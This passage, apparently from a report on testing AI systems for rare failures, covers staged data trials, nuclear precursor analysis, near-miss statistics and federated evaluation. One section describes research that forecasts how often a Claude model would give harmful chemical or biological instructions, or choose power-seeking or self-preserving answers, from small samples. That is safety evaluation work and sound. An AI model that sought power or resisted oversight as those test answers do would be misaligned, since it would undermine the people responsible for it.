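If the real cases are too few or too secret, an organisation can sometimes stage them. In December 2022 Dstl, the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), described a trial to collect images for target recognition, a task for which defence suppliers had few data sets. Dstl's staff drove tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and armoured personnel carriers around five areas of its range on Salisbury Plain and positioned them as they might appear on a battlefield, among buildings and vehicles that posed no threat. Cameras and infrared sensors recorded them at various distances and against different backgrounds, sometimes camouflaged or obscured by something such as smoke.

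Five companies (Thales, MBDA, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin and Frazer-Nash) recorded the data and gave it to the MOD, which owns the collection. The companies kept access so they could train their own systems, and other defence suppliers can use the library too. The MOD's procurement organisation managed the contracts and stored the recordings on a defence cloud service. This arrangement settled in advance who would own and store the data, a question Thales lists among the unresolved difficulties in defence. It also gave the companies a reason to contribute their sensors and staff.

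The arrangement is less suitable for independent testing. Dstl expects suppliers to use the library to train and validate their algorithms, and five of those suppliers have had the recordings from the start. A system could therefore score well because it has memorised these particular tanks on this particular grassland, rather than because it can recognise tanks in general. To test the systems fairly, the MOD would need to hold back some of the recordings, preferably all those of certain vehicles or areas of the range, or run another trial. The library also cannot be used to estimate how often a soldier would meet each vehicle, because Dstl chose which vehicles to record.

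Staging is also expensive. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes a later trial that took five days at Portland Harbour, involved around 200 scientists, service personnel, industry representatives and international partners, and recorded warships, ground vehicles and aircraft. Frazer-Nash, which coordinated the trial, says the aim was to collect the right data with the right metadata, meaning notes on what each recording shows and how it was made. Those notes are easy to take on the day but may be impossible to reconstruct later.

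### Trying out the argument with regulators

Neither pooling nor staging will yield many cases of nuclear accidents. Joint trials with regulators instead show a team early on what evidence a regulator would want.

RegLab, a project coordinated by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), brings together regulators, plant operators and technology companies for this purpose. Its first full cycle considered an AI system that would monitor live data from many sensors for behaviour outside a nuclear plant's expected range. According to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, the hope was to detect faults early, manage changing risks and schedule maintenance better. The most ambitious aim was to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits.

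The system was hypothetical. Participants described how it would be used and wrote a mock case for its safety, security and environmental protection, then examined both documents over two workshops. About 30 people attended the Toronto workshop in October 2025, and organisations from seven countries took part in the project.

In findings published in 2026, participants concluded that being able to explain an AI system's output is essential but not enough where a failure could have serious consequences. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* emphasises defence in depth, the use of several protective layers so that safety never depends on just one. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) gives the example of checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. If an AI system mistook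 a failing pump for a healthy one, it might clearly explain its wrong conclusion, but a physics model could show that the reported flow and temperature are inconsistent.

The other main finding was that participants wanted representative, well-governed data sets and did not think plenty of data was enough. They suggested that someone independent should verify the data, that auditors should be able to trace its source, and that tight limits should keep the system from operating in conditions outside its training. They also recommended common metadata and categories across the industry. Plants already collect large amounts of data, but a normal year at a reactor contains few of the faults the system would have to detect. Records from another plant help only if both plants describe their faults in the same way.

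RegLab used an imaginary system, so it couldn't produce failure rates or new fault records. Its agreement across countries is also limited. The Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) say in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others may still want to make their own assessment.

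Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has held similar trials at home, with proposals from industry. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers two uses of AI to interpret images, which ONR examined with other regulators and with companies including Sellafield and Rolls-Royce Submarines. ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it says this is not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team would assess any real application. Companies that take part learn which questions to expect, but they still have to produce the evidence.

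### Merging cases from several holders

A team with cases from more than one source has to make them comparable, because different sources can use the same word for different events. In the invented table below, a driverless car has six encounters in 10,000 miles. One company counts a near miss whenever the car comes within a metre of another road user, and another whenever the car brakes hard.

| Encounter | Closest distance | Hard braking | Within one metre | Braked hard |
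|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist squeezes past in a narrow street | 0.6 m | No | Counted | – |
| Van stops alongside in a queue | 0.5 m | No | Counted | – |
| Motorcyclist overtakes | 0.7 m | No | Counted | – |
| Pedestrian steps out and the car stops | 0.8 m | Yes | Counted | Counted |
| Vehicle ahead stops suddenly | 3 m | Yes | – | Counted |
| Pedestrian jumps clear of a car that never slowed | 1.5 m | No | – | – |
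| **Total** | | | **4** | **2** |

The first definition gives twice as many near misses as the second for the same driving, and only one encounter appears in both counts. Neither definition includes the last encounter, which is the most worrying of the six because the car may not have detected the pedestrian at all. Holders should therefore share the underlying measurements, such as distance, speed and braking, as well as their labels. The team can then apply one definition to everyone's records and change it if it misses something important.

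Next, the team has to remove duplicates. NHTSA expects to receive 9,574 submissions a year under its order, but 445 of them would be updates to earlier reports. Counting every submission as a crash would overstate the total by about 5 percent. When a company has sent several versions of a report, NHTSA uses the latest in its charts. It also found that some companies had labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse, so merging the reports by system type would have misclassified some crashes.

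Two companies can also report the same crash, for example if one built the car and the other supplied its software. The current order usually requires only one report, and NHTSA encourages a company that files a second to give the first report's number in its written account. But companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written account confidential, so outsiders may not see the link. They would have to compare dates, places and vehicles, and could still mistake two similar crashes on the same day for one. In a pooled scheme, the trusted body should match the records before it removes the identifying details, because nobody will be able to match them reliably afterwards.

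If a company doesn't disclose its exposure, such as miles driven, the team has to leave that company's cases out when it calculates how often near misses occur. Suppose one company has three near misses in a million miles and another has five but won't disclose its mileage. Dividing all eight by a million miles would give a meaningless rate. The second company's cases can still help to train or test a system.

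The last difficulty is that people don't report every event. If an airline has 100 dangerous landings and its crews report 80 percent of them, it will have 80 reports. If another has 300 and its crews report 10 percent, it will have only 30 reports and will look safer.

Comparing two independent sources can show roughly how many cases both missed. Aviation often has both written reports and automatic recordings from the aircraft. Suppose the recordings show 40 unstable landings, crews report 30, and 12 appear in both. The crews reported 12 of the 40 recorded landings, or 30 percent. If they reported the same share of all unstable landings, their 30 reports imply a total of about 100. The two sources together contain 58 different landings, so about 42 would be in neither.

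This estimate depends on the sources being independent and on accurate matching. If the worst landings are more likely to appear in both sources, the true total will be above 100. If poor records led the team to match only six of the 12 landings that appear in both, the estimate would double to 200.

### Who else should see the cases

People who want wider release argue that outsiders find things that those who hold the data miss or have no reason to publish. Access to crash reports let Understanding AI work out how often other vehicles had run into the back of Waymo's cars. Developers can also use public cases to test their systems against failures that happened to others. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls compulsory reporting essential to the regulator's safety work. Some commenters on the order also asked for independent checks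 on what companies submit. NHTSA declined, saying verification would delay the reports and increase the burden on companies, and that it already investigates where necessary.

There are two main arguments against wider release. The first is that it can help adversaries. This argument is strongest for military systems, because an enemy can exploit a weakness long before engineers fix it. The second, made by the FAA, is that people report less candidly if they expect publicity. According to Business Aviation Insider, supporters of ASAP, an American reporting programme for pilots and mechanics, say it works because it protects the people who come forward.

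The FAA and NHTSA take opposite positions on publication, and each position makes sense for the events the agency deals with. A car crash on a public street usually leaves witnesses, damage and often a police report. NHTSA reasons that this kind of information is already widely available, so it publishes the reports every month, without personal details or anything companies have claimed as confidential business information. It can also check companies' reports against police and media reports to see whether anything was left out. In the air, the crew may be the only people who know about a near miss, and if they don't report it, the FAA might never find out.

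This suggests publishing events that others would notice anyway, and giving more protection to those that only an insider could reveal. A chatbot's dangerous answer may appear on social media within hours, whereas an AI error that a plant operator catches and corrects may leave no trace outside the control room. A holder can also give vetted researchers more detail than it gives the public. For military weaknesses, even that may be too much, and outsiders may only ever see a short summary.

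## Learn more from each real case

A team can learn a lot from one incident because many things happen during it. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from events too rare to give them much experience. Some organisations study the event in more detail and consider several interpretations of it. Others study near misses, or events that could have happened if something had gone differently.

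The last section gave the invented example of a pedestrian who jumped clear of a driverless car that never slowed. The incident is a single entry in a table of near misses, but the car may have recorded hundreds of camera frames and all of its software's output for them. The camera may never have had a clear view of her, the detector may have found her and then lost her, or the planning software may have predicted that she would stay on the kerb. Each of these causes would need a different repair.

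Software makes it fairly easy to study what could have happened. Engineers can brighten the same recording and run the detector on it again. If it now finds the pedestrian, poor light probably contributed to the miss. This works only while the car's behaviour stays the same. A car that braked earlier would have recorded different pictures, so the engineers need a simulator to find out whether it would have stopped in time. They also have only one encounter, however many frames they study. It helps to explain how the failure happened, but it is very little evidence of how often it will happen.

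Investigators can easily read too much into one event. If a system fails to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat pushing a pram on a wet road, any of those details might explain the failure, and so might something nobody noticed. March and colleagues point out that organisations need to agree on an interpretation as well as get it right. An inquiry may therefore settle on the explanation that everyone can accept.

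*Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* (2023) takes a more cautious approach, treating a lesson from one case as a conjecture that later cases will support or refute. The team can test the conjecture without waiting for another near-accident. If dark coats caused the miss, the detector should also lose people in dark coats in ordinary traffic, where there are thousands of them. If it tracks them as well as it tracks other people, the team should look for another cause.

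Near misses are ambiguous in another way, because the same event can suggest that the safeguards work or that they almost failed. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics addresses this by grading near collisions between aircraft according to what prevented the accident. One grade covers cases in which the aircraft missed each other by chance, usually by less than 100 feet, and another covers cases that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted. The last safeguard has worked if a pilot turns away in time, but if only luck keeps the aircraft apart, all the safeguards have failed, and investigators can learn nearly as much about them as they would from a crash. A log of AI near misses should also record what prevented each accident.

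### Breaking an accident into steps

A precursor is a less severe event that shares part of the causal path to the rare failure. Precursors are useful because engineers can divide the path into steps, estimate each step from events that happen more often, and multiply. If an accident requires safeguards A, B and C all to fail, then

P(accident) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given A failed) × P(C fails, given A and B failed)

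Suppose each of the three safeguards gets through 300 trials without a failure. By the 3/n rule, each fails at most about 1 percent of the time, and the product of the three bounds is one in a million. Demonstrating that rate directly would take three million trials. The team can be only about 85 percent confident that all three bounds hold at once, so the saving is a little smaller than it looks. A more serious difficulty is that the trials of B have to come from situations in which A has already failed, and there may be very few of those.

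The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this method since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor Program began shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004). For the first study, reviewers found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They drew event trees, diagrams that start with a problem, such as a loss of outside power, and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works. They estimated the chance of failure at each branch by dividing the number of recorded failures by the estimated number of times the safeguard had been called on, in tests or real events. For example, a pump that had failed three times in 1,000 starts would get a failure probability of 0.003. They also allowed for the chance that operators would fix the problem.

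The result was an estimated 2.3 × 10⁻³ severe accidents per reactor per year, or about one every four years for a fleet of 100 reactors. The same method gave 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 1980 and 1981, or about one every 60 years for a fleet of that size. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, extra protection and weaker links between failures. No American power reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island. At the earlier rate there would have been about ten such accidents by now, so the rate must have fallen or the first estimate was too high. The absence of core damage since then is consistent with the later estimate, but also with a much lower one.

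The programme had to decide how closely to model each plant. Sattison explains that a single plant provides too little operating data to support its own model, while a model of the average plant leaves out important differences between plants. In the mid-1980s the analysts compromised by grouping similar plants into classes. A team with failures from several versions of an AI system has much the same choice between analysing each version separately, pooling them all and grouping similar versions.

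### From a storm at Catawba to ten years of precursors

NRC analysts now enter what went wrong into a computer model of the plant, treat those failures as certain, and calculate the probability that further failures would have damaged the core. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event usually counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

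At the Catawba plant in 1996, a transformer shorted out during a storm and the reactor lost its outside power. Both emergency generators started, but a breaker failed to connect one of them, and the operators took 2 hours and 25 minutes to close it. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 2 × 10⁻³, so if the same combination of failures occurred 500 times, we would expect about one damaged core.

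Nuclear plants sent in 165 event reports in 2024. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), reviewers set aside 141 at the first screening and found nine precursors among the other 24. They added a tenth from an inspection finding for which the plant had filed no event report, so the event reports alone would have missed one precursor in ten. Nuclear plants have inspectors on site and face severe penalties for failing to report, so voluntary reports of AI failures will probably miss far more.

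The NRC counted 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024 and found no significant upward trend, which it takes as a sign that its oversight still works. But two of those events account for about 65 percent of the total risk, so the count is a poor measure of that total. Two such events in a decade would be unsurprising if the long-run average were anywhere between about 0.2 and 7 per decade. Precursors give analysts many more events to study than accidents do, but the most informative ones are still rare.

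### Steps that fail together

Multiplying the overall failure rates of two safeguards gives the correct joint failure rate only if they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that one mine in ten is partly buried, and that a ship's two sensors each miss half of the buried mines and find all the others. Each sensor then misses 5 percent of mines. Multiplying 5 percent by 5 percent suggests that both will miss one mine in 400, but both actually miss a quarter of the buried mines, which is one mine in 40. Any mine the first sensor misses must be buried, so the second sensor has a 50 percent chance of missing it too.

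The team can check whether the two sensors share weaknesses by looking at how the second one did on the mines that the first one missed. They can't tell this from the second sensor's score on all mines. Detectors trained on the same images are especially likely to share weaknesses, even if different companies built them.

NRC analysts look for failures that overlap in time. In one of their examples, an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and an investigation shows that it had been unable to work since the previous test. During that month, staff had taken the other generator out of service for five days of maintenance. Each event looks minor alone, but together they left the plant without either generator for five days. The analysts look back no more than a year for such overlaps, and they can miss some because plants do not usually have to report the failure of one unit when a system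 has several.

If a team cannot estimate how often a safeguard fails, it can cautiously assume that the safeguard always fails. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, discuss an example from ISO 21448, an international standard for driver assistance and automated driving. In the example, an emergency braking system might brake needlessly and cause a rear-end collision, so needless braking must happen no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. This treats every instance of needless braking as if it caused a crash, although most hurt nobody. The assumption spares the team a difficult estimate, but it sets a stricter limit, which takes more driving to demonstrate.

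### Extrapolating from near misses

Engineers can divide an accident into steps only if they know what the steps are. If they don't, they can use extreme value theory, which needs only a measurement of how close each event came to disaster. It extrapolates from the worst events seen to worse ones, and road safety researchers use it to estimate crash rates from near misses.

Suppose a car logs every encounter in which it comes within one metre of another road user, and let y be the amount by which the gap falls short of a metre. A collision then means that y reaches one metre. For a wide range of distributions, if the threshold is extreme enough, the probability that an event beyond the threshold goes at least y further is approximately

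(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ (sigma) describes how far events typically go past the threshold, and the shape ξ (xi) describes how quickly events become rarer as they get more extreme. If ξ is negative, no event can pass a certain limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, very extreme events remain comparatively likely.

The answer depends heavily on the shape parameter. Suppose the car has 50 of these near misses in 100,000 miles and σ is 0.2 metres, so a collision lies five times σ past the threshold.

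| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a collision | Expected collisions in 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 1.6 |

The last estimate is 32 times the first. Fifty near misses are too few to tell which is right, because the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, or about 0.14 here. An estimate of 0.05 would be consistent with the shapes in all three rows. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 400 near misses. The estimates differ even more further into the tail. At ten scale units, a shape of −0.1 makes a collision impossible, while a shape of 0.2 implies one for every 243 near misses.

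For predicting crashes from near misses, a measure that combines distance with speed, such as the time left before impact, would be better than distance alone. Distance alone would make the near miss with the van in the last section's queue look more dangerous than the one with the pedestrian who jumped clear. If most of the near misses come from slow queues, we would learn little about crashes at speed by extrapolating from them.

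More sophisticated statistics won't remove the need for assumptions. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that nobody can learn the probability of unseen outcomes, or of a distribution's tail, to within a given percentage without assuming something about the distribution. A test with no failures can still show that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, but not whether it is one in 10,000 or one in a billion. Betschinske and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in their review of ways to shorten road testing. They found that all the approaches had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that no alternative could fully replace driving on real roads.

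### Forecasting a chatbot's rare answers

Chatbots suit this kind of extrapolation unusually well, because researchers can measure how close a model came to a harmful answer even when it refused. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so every request has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

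Researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, they chose a specific harmful answer and calculated the probability that the model would produce it, without having to wait for the answer to appear. They then used the ten highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

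As an invented example of the pattern they relied on, suppose the most dangerous 1 percent of requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous 0.1 percent have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4. If it halves again each time requests become ten times rarer, one request in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 at least 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but its results could still be used to predict that some rarer requests would produce one at least one time in ten.

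To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the highest scores and the logarithm of how rare they are. Fitting a straight line means assuming that the shape ξ of the scores' tail is zero. This avoids estimating ξ from ten points, but the forecasts will be wrong if ξ is not zero. The theory allows two other types of tail, and the researchers suggest testing which one fits.

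When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings for these substances, 72 percent were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were probably wrong by factors of thousands, mostly where the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. When the researchers instead fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests in the test, its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, so ordinary requests were a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

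Calculating the probability of one specific answer misses equally harmful answers that are worded differently. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of when the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75 percent of the time.

The researchers also tried less hostile conditions, using 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude an ordinary role, such as a sales or medical assistant. They forecast the highest probability, across all these sets, that the model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no such answer had a probability above one half in the small test, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

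All these experiments drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when a model refuses, and the experiments did not test for that. No forecast covered more than 1,000 times as many requests as were tested. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of requests, but from a test of 1,000, the line would have to stay straight up to a million times as many requests.

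### Training on a few positives

The team may also need the same scarce cases to train the detector. Transfer learning starts with a model trained on a related task that has plenty of data, then continues training it on the real cases. For the seabed detector, the team might start with thousands of sonar images of rocks and wrecks. This assumes that the features that help to recognise wrecks, such as edges and acoustic shadows, also help to recognise mines. It can fail if the model learned to ignore something important in the earlier task. For example, a model trained to recognise wrecks of any size might give too little weight to size, which distinguishes a mine from a boulder. Large public image collections may include pictures that the team is saving for its test, so the team should check for them.

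A team with almost no examples of a failure can model normal behaviour and flag departures from it. This assumes that dangerous cases look unusual and that harmless ones mostly don't. Hodge and colleagues list faults that change a system's data, such as blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts and software that reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. A model of normal data might flag all of these along with the rare event, and someone would have to tell them apart. It can also miss failures on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic sign that a system never learned because its developers chose the settings with the best overall score. If that sign is common in the training images, a model of normal data is unlikely to flag it.

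The same idea can work in reverse, by identifying cases that are almost certainly safe so that people can concentrate on the rest. *Precluding rare outcomes by predicting their absence* (2019) reports ruling out between 17.2 and 78.6 percent of cases in its experiments without missing any rare ones. The share was larger when the outcome was rarer. But a method that caught all 40 rare cases in a test might still miss up to 7 percent of rare cases in use.

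Reweighting makes an error on a rare case count for more during training. With 28 targets and 1,248 images of clutter, a weight of about 45 on each target would give the two groups equal influence. This relies on the 28 targets being typical of other targets, and if one of them has the wrong label, the mistake counts 45 times. Reweighting also distorts the model's probabilities, because it multiplies the odds of a target by about 45. If the model gives a probability of 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, the true odds are about 1 to 45, which is a probability of about 2 percent. An operator who took the 50 percent literally would expect far more mines than there are.

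Augmentation, or training on altered copies like those Thales made, assumes that each copy could occur in reality and still deserves the same label. In side-scan sonar, an object's shadow points away from the sonar, so rotating the image by 90 degrees puts the shadow where no real recording would have it. Flipping a chest X-ray moves the heart to the right side of the body, which is a real but rare condition. Even realistic copies of a cylindrical mine will teach a model little about a wedge-shaped one, so the team needs other real cases or wholly artificial ones to cover that shape.

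A small test set makes it hard to tell which method works best. Suppose detector A finds 15 of 17 real targets and detector B finds 13 of the same 17, with A finding three that B misses and B finding one that A misses. They disagree on only four targets, and if they were equally good, A would still find at least three of those four 31 percent of the time. A team would do better to choose the method whose assumptions it can defend than the one with the highest score.

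### Split by incident before making copies

The most common error in this work is to make the altered copies before splitting the data into training and test sets. Suppose a team makes 45 copies of each of its 28 target images and moves a random fifth of the resulting 1,260 into the test set. On average, each target will have nine copies in the test set and 36 in the training set. A model that had memorised the 28 targets would score almost perfectly, so the team couldn't tell from the score how well the model would do on a new target.

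To prevent this, the team should group all the records of each incident and assign the whole group to training, validation or testing. It should make altered copies only after this split, and only from the training incidents. The test should use the original recordings.

It can be hard to tell which records come from the same incident. Four sonar passes over the same mine belong together, as do neighbouring frames of a video, two scans of one patient, and two companies' reports of the same crash. Sometimes the groups need to be larger. If a detector has to work in seas absent from its training data, the team should hold back every recording from at least one sea, because recordings from the same area may share a seabed type and a sonar type.

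A team with very few incidents can use every one for both training and testing without leakage. If the 28 images show only seven objects, the team can train seven models, leaving out all the images of a different object each time, and test each model on the object left out. The results apply to the training method rather than the final detector, which the team will normally train on all seven objects. They are reliable only if the team fixes its settings beforehand.

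## Train and test across organisations without pooling the data

Holders who won't release their records may still agree to run someone else's software on them. In federated evaluation, each holder runs the same frozen model on its own cases and returns only the number of trials and the number of hits. "Frozen" means nobody changes the model or its alarm threshold during the test. The earlier recall calculations use only those two numbers, so this simple method is often enough for validation.

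*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open platform for testing medical AI. A hospital downloads three pieces of software. One converts its scans to a common format and checks them for errors, one contains the model, and one compares the model's predictions with the hospital's labels. The hospital needs no network connection while the test runs, and it sends the scores only if it approves them. The scores contain far less information than the updates that sites exchange when they train a model together, so the risk to patients' privacy is lower. The developer also takes a risk, because every hospital receives a copy of its model.

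### Adding up the counts

In the hypothetical inventory for the seabed detector, a navy held 40 mines, a survey company 12 suspicious objects and a university 9 dummy mines. Suppose divers have confirmed that the company's objects are mines, and the detector finds all 61 targets. At 95 percent confidence, the navy's result alone supports a recall of at least 93 percent, the company's at least 78 percent and the university's at least 72 percent. The combined results support a recall of at least 95 percent.

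The pooled figure is easiest to interpret if the detector has about the same recall everywhere. If it doesn't, a perfect score still supports an average of 95 percent over these 61 targets, because a mixture of easy and hard targets is no more likely to produce a clean run than 61 targets of average difficulty. But it doesn't support 95 percent at each site. Here is a less fortunate result:

| Holder | Targets | Missed | Recall | Recall supported at 95% confidence |
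|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 40 | 2 | 95% | 85% |
| Survey company | 12 | 6 | 50% | 25% |
| University | 9 | 0 | 100% | 72% |
| All three | 61 | 8 | 87% | 78% |

If all the targets were equally hard, six or more of the eight misses would fall on the company's 12 targets only about four times in 10,000, so something about those targets is different. The company may use another type of sonar or survey a muddier seabed, or its labels may be wrong. The team should find out which before it combines anything.

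If the difference is real, the team should report each site separately and weight the results by where the detector will work. If a ship met half its mines in the company's waters and half in the navy's, the detector's expected recall would be about 73 percent, well below the pooled 87 percent. Data holders can also split their counts by seabed type and distance, so that the team can combine results from similar conditions. Or the team can exclude muddy seabeds from its claim until it has a better detector.

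Before the test, the holders have to agree on what counts as a hit and remove duplicates and cases used in training, because counts can't be broken down into individual cases later. Small counts can also reveal confidential information. If a holder has only one case, its count reveals exactly how the detector did on that case.

### Training one model at many sites

Federated learning trains a model across several organisations by exchanging model updates instead of records. A central server sends the current model to each organisation. Each organisation trains it on its own records and sends back an update, which is the change in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server applies the average of these updates to the model and sends out the new version. This process repeats until the model stops improving.

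In the standard method, federated averaging, the server weights each site by its number of records. If site k has n_k of the N records and proposes the change Δ_k, the parameters w become

w + Σ (n_k / N) × Δ_k

Weighting each site by its number of records can reduce the influence of rare cases too much. Suppose one site has 500 records, including 10 failures, and another has 10,000 records, including 2 failures. The smaller site has 83 percent of the failures but gets only 4.8 percent of the weight. If training at the smaller site adds 1 to the parameter that makes the model react to a failure, and training at the larger site leaves that parameter unchanged, the average rises by only 0.048.

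Pooling the records would not solve this by itself. If each site took one training step per round, the weighted average would equal the step taken by a model trained on all 10,500 records, of which only 0.11 percent would be failures. Federated learning adds to the problem because sites usually take many steps between exchanges, which lets the larger site's model drift further towards its ordinary cases. And since nobody sees all the records, the model might miss the failures without anyone noticing.

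The most direct remedy is to reweight the failures at every site, as in ordinary training. With 10,488 ordinary records and 12 failures, each failure would get a weight of 874. If the server then weights the sites by their reweighted totals, the smaller site's share rises from 4.8 to 44 percent. Weighting sites by their number of failures would give it 83 percent, but the model would then learn about ordinary cases mainly from that site's 490 ordinary records. Either way, someone at the smaller site should first check the labels on its ten failures.

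Sites can also train for less time between exchanges, which limits the drift but may make the model less accurate. *Navigating real-world challenges*, a case study on tissue images, reports an average tumour-outlining score of 0.55 when sites went through their data once per round and 0.75 when they went through it 20 times. The longer run took 25 days instead of four. Whatever the settings, the team should choose the final version by its recall on failures at each site rather than by its average score.

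### Brain tumours at 71 sites

The best-known demonstration of federated learning on a rare condition is a study of glioblastoma, a brain tumour that affects about 3 people in 100,000. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, used scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents to train and test a model that outlines the tumour. They started with a model trained on 231 public cases from 16 sites. Another 49 sites then trained it on their own patients for 73 rounds, each keeping back a fifth of its cases to check the model. The researchers kept the last six sites out of training and used them to test the model on data from new hospitals.

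The researchers scored each outline by its overlap with one approved by experts, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For the tumour core, the part that matters most to a surgeon, the public model averaged 0.62 on the cases that sites had held back. The final model scored 33 percent higher than the public model on those cases and 27 percent higher at the six outside sites.

Much of this gain came from having more data than the public model, regardless of how the sites combined it. Adding data also stopped helping quite early, as an intermediate model trained on 2,471 cases did about as well at the outside sites as the final one, with no statistically significant difference. Earlier simulations by some of the same researchers had found that federated training nearly matched pooling for this task. *Navigating real-world challenges* reports similar results. Federated training scored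 0.806 and pooled training 0.816 on outlining tumours, and they scored 0.704 and 0.675 respectively on detecting a type of immune cell. But that comparison used data split evenly among three sites, and real organisations rarely have such similar data.

The glioblastoma study also did not test whether the model could pick out a few failures among thousands of ordinary cases. Glioblastoma is rare in the population, but every patient in the study had it.

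Bad data is hard to find when only the organisation that holds it can see it. One hospital, Site 48, had outlined some tumours wrongly, and the researchers noticed its low scores only after training had ended. They think its 46 cases were too few to harm the shared model. The weighting that protects a model from a small site with bad labels will also reduce the influence of a small site with good records of a rare failure.

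In the 2022 round of a follow-up competition, 32 institutions used MedPerf to run 41 tumour-outlining models on their own patients' data. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) found that the models did well at many institutions but worse at others, and that even the top-ranked model failed on individual cases. A pooled average would have hidden these differences and failures. They suggest that current models may need adapting to each institution before wide use.

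The competition also had teams simulate federated training, and those that trained on only some of the sites in each round got better models in less time. Some teams alternated rounds that skipped the slowest sites, which had the most data, with rounds that included every site. That is sensible for a common tumour, but a team looking for rare failures should first check that it isn't skipping the site that has them.

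### Hiding the updates

Model updates can reveal a site's records even if the records never leave the site. In a simple model that predicts a probability p from a list of measurements x, where the true answer y is 0 or 1, the training step for one record is proportional to (p − y) × x. A site that trained on a single record would therefore send the server that record's measurements, multiplied by a constant. Updates from large neural networks are harder to read, but Pati and colleagues list extracting training data from them among the remaining threats.

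Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single update. It also works for test counts, such as the misses in the table above, where the navy had 2, the company 6 and the university none. Each pair of holders secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose the navy and the company agree on 17, the navy and the university on 5, and the company and the university on 9. The navy sends 2 + 17 + 5 = 24, the company sends 6 − 17 + 9 = −2, and the university sends 0 − 5 − 9 = −14. Each message reveals little on its own, but the random numbers cancel when the messages are added, leaving the total of 8 misses. Real systems use much larger random numbers and wrap the totals round, like hours on a clock, so that each message alone reveals nothing.

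This hides each holder's number from the server and the other holders. They still have to trust that the server isn't working with most of the participants, because the navy and the university could together subtract their own counts from 8 and learn the company's. They also have to trust each other to report their numbers honestly. A team that sees only the total of 8 can't tell that six of the misses came from one holder, which would have warned it that the sites differ. The holders could group sites by seabed or sonar type and release one total per group, if each group has several members.

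An enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides its contents from the rest of the computer, including the operating system, and from whoever runs the machine. The chip can sign a statement identifying the software inside, so participants can check it before sending anything. Pati and colleagues averaged the hospitals' updates inside an Intel enclave on their central server, which kept the updates confidential. An enclave can also hold both a secret model and secret test records, so a manufacturer could test its detector on a navy's mine records without either giving the other its model or records.

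Both sides would still have to trust the chip's maker and the software in the enclave. Software that nobody had inspected could leak records through its output. An attacker outside the enclave may also learn something about the data, for example from how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Pati and colleagues considered enclaves and encrypted connections sufficient for a network of hospitals that already trusted each other, but rival manufacturers might need more protection.

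### Differential privacy and the lone case

Secure aggregation and enclaves protect the inputs, but the finished model may still give them away. Someone with access to a detector that has memorised the only mine of its type may be able to work out that the mine was in the training data. Differential privacy limits this by adding randomness, so that no single record can change the result much. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

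Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

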